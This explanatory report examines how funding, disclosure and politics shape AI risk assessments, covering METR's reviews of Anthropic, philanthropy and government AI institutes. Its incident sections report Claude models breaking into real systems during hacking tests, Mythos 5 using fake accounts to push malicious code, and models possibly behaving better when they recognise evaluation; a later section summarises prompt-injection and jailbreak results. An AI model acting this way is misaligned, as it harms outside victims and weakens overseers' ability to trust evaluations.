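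Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, received two further rounds of review, the first on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

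The second round, which had different terms, covered AI that speeds up AI research. It produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| | Misalignment, 20 October | AI research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Only the internal version of the risk report | The internal version and extensive other non-public data |
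| Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Veto it, or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Made no redactions; METR changed some wording after its comments | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the July models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

There were no redactions in October, but Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. There was a respectable reason to withhold them, since describing them in detail might help people evade the monitoring. Still, the omission made Anthropic look better, and outsiders know about it only because METR had read the internal version.

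In November, METR got more access, but Anthropic also redacted more. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Those removals may be good for safety as well as for Anthropic. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings, which makes it harder to suppress evidence quietly. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where they might have disagreed.

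The public version of a finding can leave out uncertainty stated in the private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out the possibility of a higher figure, and that omission suited Anthropic.

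### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It kept the problems secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the funding caused a dispute.

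A contractor for Epoch complained the next month that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

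None of this showed that OpenAI had cheated. When Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than the December score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems, and an OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. But because of the secrecy, forecasters who read the December score could not discount it properly. If they had known that OpenAI paid for the test and held most of the answers, they could have waited for Epoch's own result.

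### When companies publish bad news

Companies have also published findings that embarrassed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

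Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. That search had missed a batch of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case while assembling material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In its assessment, Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

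Anthropic was less candid with Congress. In a letter, it said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a statement it later walked back. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

Britain's AISI made another case public. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI reported the behaviour in August and published an investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both reports, Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's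 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the reports differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. The first explanation is much more flattering to a developer, and someone who read only one of the reports might not have known that the question was open.

A company can gain from publishing bad news about its models. Customers and recruits may trust it more, and an account of a model breaking into real systems advertises what the model can do. Publishing first may also be less damaging than waiting for someone else to do so. In the worked example of a company deciding whether to study a harm, the answer depended on how likely the harm was to become public anyway. The break-ins were likely to become public because they had outside victims, whom Anthropic notified. Anthropic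 also filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and American law requires companies doing so to disclose their important risks.

OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face break-in, ABC News reports. Hugging Face could have made it public anyway, so the disclosure alone is weak evidence of candour. OpenAI's decision to ask METR to investigate is stronger evidence, because an outside evaluator might reach conclusions that OpenAI would have left out of its own report.

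Amodei defends Anthropic's record by listing steps that went against its business interests, including delaying Mythos and supporting a California AI safety law. Such steps are reasonable evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose gestures that required little sacrifice. But they don't show how many findings the company withheld. A company that publishes five embarrassing results may have found only those five, or it may have found 50.

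Outsiders can't judge how selectively a company publishes without knowing how many findings it withheld. Companies could register important tests before running them, as drug companies now do with many trials, so that outsiders would notice missing results. An evaluator with access could also read a random sample of unpublished findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a random share of pollution readings. If 20 of a company's 80 unpublished findings were serious, an evaluator who picked ten at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. The evaluator would need the right to report how many serious findings it saw, even if the company could redact the details.

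Sampling would not reveal studies that the company never allowed to start. To find those, the evaluator would also need to see the proposals that managers rejected and speak to the researchers who made them without putting their jobs at risk.

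## Philanthropic money and the AI forecasts it commissioned

The outside groups that examine AI companies rely mostly on donations, and so do many of the people who forecast AI risk. Their largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises the foundation on where to give. Coefficient Giving has also employed its own forecasters, whose work helped it decide how much AI mattered compared with other causes.

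### Who gives, and how much

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8bn since 2014. Much of that went to global health and other causes unrelated to AI. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimates that philanthropies spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9bn to $15bn) as on AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450m to $750m for AI safety. It describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of this money but gives no percentage. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half.

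Two groups, Redwood Research and METR, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. METR received $17m in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Open Philanthropy had earlier supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

Several other large donors made their money in technology or cryptocurrency. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. That year, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665m to the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500m in Anthropic. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, paid for work on AI risk until the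 exchange collapsed in November 2022.

FTX's administrators later sold the Anthropic shares. ImpactAlpha reported in *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* that Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network was among those interested. The Omidyar Network also helped fund Strauss and colleagues' work on the neglect of deployment research, so donors who worry about catastrophes are not the only ones interested in owning part of Anthropic.

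### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the gifts that the company, its founders and its staff have pledged to charity are worth about $250bn.

| Gift | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: 5% of the company's shares | $70bn | The company has transferred the shares, but to a fund it owns |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20bn | Most staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
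| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46bn | The company adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on when the employee joined |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | Not legally binding |

The two staff figures rescale a TechCrunch estimate made at about $95 a share, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports.

The gift to the fund is the best documented of these. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, promised the fund 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The registration statement for the company's listing, filed eight days later, records a contribution of 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the passage and points out that the filing does not mention a stockholder vote. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises another 50% and stays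 there for several months.

The board also decides where the fund's money goes, until it approves a different arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. That gives the fund some distance from shareholders, but it is still a company fund, and a researcher who took its money to study Anthropic's models would be working for the company they were studying.

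The founders' pledge is less certain. Anthropic announced it publicly, but describes such pledges in its registration statement as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, 80% of their combined holdings is worth about $112bn.

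Anthropic and its founders have not said how much of this money would go to research on AI risk, and the company plans to keep its own safety research in-house. But 1% of the total would equal three to five years of philanthropic spending on AI safety at the level Coefficient Giving estimated for 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation could add more. Its 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130bn, according to Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

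Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Their spokesman told the New York Times that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He would not name the nonprofit. The stake is worth billions, according to the Times article, much of which Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

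In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) alleged that the nonprofit is Good Ventures and that it holds more than $7bn of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio. The spokesman's statement confirms neither claim. American private foundations must report their investments in annual tax returns, so a return covering 2025 could show whether the claims are true. If Bass is right, the couple no longer profit personally from the stock they transferred, but the largest funder of AI safety has more to give away whenever Anthropic's shares rise.

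### A funder that forecast its own priorities

Open Philanthropy chose AI as a priority before it had detailed forecasts. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, wrote that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of being developed within 20 years. Around the start of 2019 the organisation began building a "worldview investigations" team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes.

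The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the team and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

- AI soon: transformative AI may be only decades away. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote reports on the likely date.
- AI fast: AI may go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Davidson modelled how quickly.
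- AI big: AI may transform the economy. Davidson and David Roodman studied whether it could cause explosive growth.
- AI bad: AI may cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that seek power, and Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about small groups of people using AI to seize it.

Each of the four hypotheses, if true, makes AI safety grants more valuable. A team that investigates them can still find them false, but it is less likely to find a reason to spend the money on something else. However, the topics do not look chosen to please AI companies, because the companies' own leaders would be among the people best placed to seize power with AI.

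The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it, and then either agree or show them the mistake. That is a good defence against a results effect, though Carlsmith admits the team expected few people to read the reports so closely. The staff also had close ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and both he and Carlsmith have since joined the company.

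### Cotra's timelines report

The most influential of these forecasts was Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). It used biology to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, and then estimated when someone could afford it.

1. Carlsmith had estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative AI would need somewhat more than that to run.
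2. Cotra then considered six ways to estimate the computation needed for training. The lowest starts from what a brain performs between birth and adulthood: 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, makes 10<sup>24</sup>. The highest starts from what all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>. She weighted the six by how plausible she found them.
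3. Finally, she projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much companies would spend.

Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by around 2050.

The dates depend heavily on the third step. Suppose training a transformative system takes 10,000 times as much computation as a company can now afford. Cotra assumed, roughly, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed every three years, and that spending doubles every two years. At those rates, a company could afford the system in about 11 years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months. If that rate replaces Cotra's figure for algorithms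 and her other two assumptions stay the same, the wait falls to about five and a half years.

Epoch is a Coefficient Giving grantee, so the funder paid for evidence that progress was faster than one of its own forecasts had assumed. Cotra had already shortened her timeline in August 2022, when she raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35% and brought her median forward to about 2040.

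Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Cotra's benchmark for a transformed world was economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, and in late 2026 the world economy is growing far more slowly.

### Prizes and panels

Funders have also offered to pay outsiders to challenge their forecasts. In September 2022 FTX's Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5m for arguments that substantially changed its views. One of those views was that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work), if developed by 2070, would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control. FTX collapsed two months later, before the fund had awarded the main prizes.

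Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and gave $225,000 to six essays, most of which argued that AI was less dangerous or further off than its own staff expected. One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. They argued that people who expected AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them, would save less, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates were low, so financial markets did not seem to expect either outcome. Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would be deceptive by default.

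The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay for answers it disagreed with. But a prize is a single payment, while a grant can support a researcher for years. Testing whether the funder also supported sceptics' careers would require counting how many people who gave such answers later received grants.

Much of the panel forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which started out with about $6m from Open Philanthropy. The institute's first large project, in 2022, was a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. The institute published both figures, although the lower one weakened the case for its funder's priorities.

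The institute then paid 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments apparently did not expose a weakness in the worried group's high estimates, which may be some evidence that grants were not the main reason for them. However, the worried group did not persuade the sceptics either.

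### Did the funded forecasts run early or late?

Few funded forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. In most of those that have, AI gained the predicted ability sooner than the forecasters expected.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used Open Philanthropy money to hire forecasters through the company Hypermind. They predicted the best score AI would reach on MATH, a set of school competition problems. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants did not expect AI to match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work before 2030. Coefficient Giving noted in October 2025 that models had reached some of those abilities within months.

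In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a donation-funded nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast written as a scenario. Its predictions for 2025 turned out to be early when the team later checked them against events.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Late |
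| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI reached the gold standard in July 2025 | Late |
| AI matches virologists at troubleshooting | Mostly after 2030 | Partly true in 2025 | Late |
| *AI 2027*, progress during 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace | Early |
| Transformative AI (Cotra, 2020) | 15% chance by 2036 | Not yet | Unknown |

The first three forecasts predicted that AI progress would come later than it did, the opposite of what a funder that wanted AI to seem imminent would have hoped for. But they are not independent tests, because the same burst of progress in language models made all three late, much as one mistaken belief about Soviet aims raised every agency's missile estimate. Forecasters without philanthropic money may have been just as late. Measuring the funder's effect would require comparing funded and unfunded forecasters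 on the same questions, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's climate projections.

The table also provides almost no evidence about how dangerous AI is. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 participants on questions that had since been resolved, it found no clear relation between their accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still overestimate the danger. Coefficient Giving's appeal for funders used the virology survey to suggest that a danger was arriving sooner than expected. The survey participants had estimated that an AI able to match top virologists on the tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. AI reached that level early, but whether this has raised the risk that much is still a matter of judgement.

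### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In mid-2024 Good Ventures decided to withdraw from several areas that Open Philanthropy had been funding, including digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally) and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates.

Moskovitz said in an online discussion that each additional area used up the foundation's time, attention and reputation as well as its money, and gave critics more to attack. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had also lost Good Ventures funding, argued that worries about reputation had increasingly constrained Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2023, and that poor communication with the donors made this worse. Open Philanthropy disputed his account, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

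Both accounts describe an effect on which questions get studied. Coefficient Giving still says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. In these cases, the staff who evaluate the work think it is worth funding, but the donor declines for other reasons. A donor is entitled to do that, but when one donor provides most of a field's money, its dislike of controversy can decide the field's research agenda.

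The work on digital minds continued with different funders. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund set up a joint programme in 2025 to fund research on whether AI could be sentient. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare in 2024 and started a programme on the subject the next year. It also had Eleos AI Research, a new nonprofit, assess Claude Opus 4 before release.

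Anthropic's funding creates a different conflict of interest. A finding that its models have interests of their own could limit how it trains and sells them, while an inconclusive finding does it little harm and makes it look conscientious. Good Ventures had no such stake in the answer. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Projects that failed to find another donor are harder to trace, so the record probably makes the withdrawal look less damaging than it was.

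### Charges of exaggeration

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the complaint in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that researchers and organisations who say powerful AI is near attract money and attention, while people who doubt it gain little by saying so. By "scam" she meant a pattern that incentives can sustain without much conscious lying. She compared it with Japan's computing project of the 1980s, which raised money on hopes for AI that it did not fulfil. She thought secrecy made the problem worse, because some organisations would not publish the research that supposedly supported their short timelines.

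AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than most forecasters expected, which seriously weakens the suggestion that the forecast dates were too early. Taylor's point about incentives still holds, because people can make a correct forecast for bad reasons, and the same incentives could mislead them when progress slows.

Political criticism focuses more on alarm about AI than on forecast dates. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the company they are meant to restrain. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has catalogued hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to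 Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration has since attacked the movement itself for promoting AI "doom", though critics of these attacks call them a distraction from growing public worry.

A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10m on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40m in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But knowing who donated doesn't show whether they acted out of self-interest or sincere belief. Sacks was also a technology investor, so his side of the argument had money behind it too.

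### Charges of going easy on AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. Before Anthropic's listing, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that it would send billions of dollars to the movement.

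Such ties could lead grantees to soften their criticism of Anthropic, be harder on OpenAI, or prefer policies that Anthropic would accept, even if no donor gave an order. Like Prendergast's "yes men", grantees might do this even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

Moskovitz's statement on the day of the listing is evidence against a simple version of the charge. He said that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and later campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. But rich donors risk less by arguing against their own financial interests than a researcher whose salary depends on their grants risks by misjudging what they would tolerate.

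### Telling the charges apart

Bass alleges that the same money pays for alarm about AI and makes METR too dependent to judge Anthropic fairly. Both charges could be true. A funder with Anthropic shares would gain if people thought AI was powerful and arriving soon, but would lose if governments stopped companies from building it. Its money might therefore encourage both dramatic forecasts and mild remedies.

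| Comparison | If the money inflates alarm | If the money protects AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of AI's abilities, against events | Early | No clear prediction |
| Estimates of danger by funded and unfunded people with the same evidence | Funded estimates higher | Funded estimates lower where a company's own models are concerned |
| One evaluator's verdicts on Anthropic and its rivals | Harsh on all of them | Gentler on Anthropic |
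| Grantees' policies as Anthropic's value rises | Growing demands for restriction | Fewer demands to halt development |

The first comparison is mostly evidence against inflated alarm, at least about dates. There is little evidence on the third, but it does not support Bass, since METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports even when it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has compared METR's treatment of several companies case by case, and such a comparison would be complicated because METR has more access to some companies than to others.

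The last comparison is the most promising, because the value of Anthropic's shares has changed far more since early 2025 than the donors' stated beliefs have. Researchers could compare grantees' policy proposals from before and after the rise with those of similar groups that take no money from Anthropic's investors. If both groups' proposals changed in the same way, new evidence about AI would be a more likely cause than the rise in share value. The comparison should include proposals that groups considered and dropped, because self-censorship would appear there first.

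An experiment could isolate the effect of the funder's name on forecasts. Forecasters would receive the same evidence and fee, but each would be told, at random, that Coefficient Giving, an AI company or a neutral university had commissioned the work. The experiment would be cheap, though it would need deception or several real clients and would miss the slower effects of hiring and friendship.

### The call for more funders

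Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. In its October 2025 appeal, it said that its large share of the field was a reason for other donors to come in, because they "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". For example, it said it had been late to see that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. It also said that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. An extra dollar from another donor may therefore allow Good Ventures to give such a group another.

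The appeal also promoted Coefficient Giving's own advice to donors. Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, a figure that depends on its own view of the risks. It advises more than 20 individual donors who give to AI safety. If they follow its recommendations, the money comes from more people, but the same staff still help choose which questions get funded. The appeal did, though, also point donors to two independent advisers, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

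Since then Coefficient Giving has gone further. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new organisations to take on AI safety problems "that no one owns". Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as new donors arrived, Pollard reports.

Many of those donors will be rich because of AI. According to Stan, Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have both listed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth in AI. Having a hundred donors would protect a grantee from one donor's whims, but not from their common financial interest if they all held Anthropic shares. METR refuses donations from staff at the leading AI companies, which guards against that,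 but it will give up more money as those staff become some of the field's richest potential donors.

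## Governments as buyers of AI risk assessments

Governments could pay for research on AI risk without relying on fortunes made from AI. But they have interests of their own, which can change suddenly after an election. If officials choose risks by how dangerous they seem, their list should change when AI changes or when researchers learn something new. If the list changes after an election while AI stays much the same, politics is the likelier cause. British and American documents since 2023 make it possible to look for both kinds of change, though AI itself changed often in that period.

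### Britain's change of name

Britain's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, promising that it would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) gave examples of the serious risks the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyberattacks had been priorities from the start. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists new partners in defence and cybersecurity. Kyle's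 department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The UK's AI Security Institute dropped its focus on bias in AI, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been on security.

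The research agenda that the institute published in May 2025 mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth. It still covered AI that acts without supervision, how to keep AI under control, and AI's ability to manipulate people. Work on bias was the clearest loss, and nothing researchers had learned since 2023 suggested bias had become less of a problem. However, Britain's equality and data protection regulators already dealt with discrimination, so the government may have seen the institute's work on it as duplication.

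The announcement therefore made the change look larger than it was, and foreign politics may explain why. Three days earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Kyle's remarks about unleashing AI to grow the economy struck "a very similar note", according to Fortune (2025). On the day of the renaming, Britain also announced a partnership with Anthropic. A government's list of risks is partly a message to allies and investors, so it is an unreliable guide to what its researchers do.

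### The American list under two presidents

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered weapons, hacking, discrimination and AI that evades human control. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, inside the standards agency NIST. In July 2024 NIST published a guide to generative AI that listed 12 risks, including harmful bias, false information and environmental damage.

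President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety and fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), narrowed its remit to "demonstrable risks" and charged it with promoting American standards.

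The AI Action Plan followed in July. It directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to look for problems in their AI systems, and to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those three subjects overlap with three of the 12 risks in NIST's 2024 guide. The plan still supported safety research. Its priorities include interpretability, testing and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

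| Risk | Biden administration, 2023–24 | Trump administration, 2025 | Report commissioned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| AI evading human control | Listed | A research topic, but not one of CAISI's named examples | Listed |
| Discrimination | Listed | References to diversity, equity and inclusion to go | Not listed |
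| Misinformation | Listed | References to go | Not listed |
| Chinese propaganda and censorship in AI models | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Hacking and biological weapons stayed on the list throughout, but discrimination and misinformation, on which the two parties disagree, came off within months of a change of president. AI improved during those months, but the improvements solved neither problem. The earlier list also reflected political priorities, since discrimination mattered a great deal to the voters who had elected Biden.

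New AI capabilities also changed government policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how President Trump, who had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing 15 months later to have the White House vet the most powerful new models. The main reason was a new class of models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security flaws very quickly. The same president and party were in power, so a change in interests is a poor explanation for the reversal, unless they had come to worry about being blamed for a disaster.

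### Evaluations of Chinese models

The Action Plan's instruction to examine Chinese models led to CAISI's best-known report, an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published at the end of September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and federal agencies.

- Ability: the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
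- Cost: one American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance.
- Hijacking: AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.
- Jailbreaks: when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
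- Propaganda: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results suited the government that paid for them, but that does not make them wrong. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so other researchers can repeat many of the tests.

The choice of models is easier to question. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the American institute was renamed, its most prominent reports were about Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison. In 2025 its staff also found an attack that could take over the computer OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and it worked about half the time. The public learned of this flaw only after OpenAI had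 fixed it, which is normal practice in computer security, whereas the weaknesses of Chinese models were presented to the public as a reason to avoid using them.

Access may explain part of the difference. American companies let the office test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and might stop if it published embarrassing comparisons. The office doesn't need such agreements for the many Chinese models it can download. If access were the whole explanation, the office would publish equally prominent reports on American models that anyone can download.

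A later evaluation suggests that CAISI's staff could still report inconvenient findings. They found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking gave heavily censored answers in Chinese but relatively uncensored ones in English, Spanish and Arabic. This weakened the case that the model would feed propaganda to Americans, but CAISI published it. Findings on propaganda later disappeared from CAISI's evaluations. That work may have become less useful to the administration as well as harder to staff.

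### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government with "super intelligence", or SI. Anyone who tracks official priorities by counting how often terms appear will have to account for the change.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity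 and "dual-use applications" (both civilian and military), and "model control and accountability".

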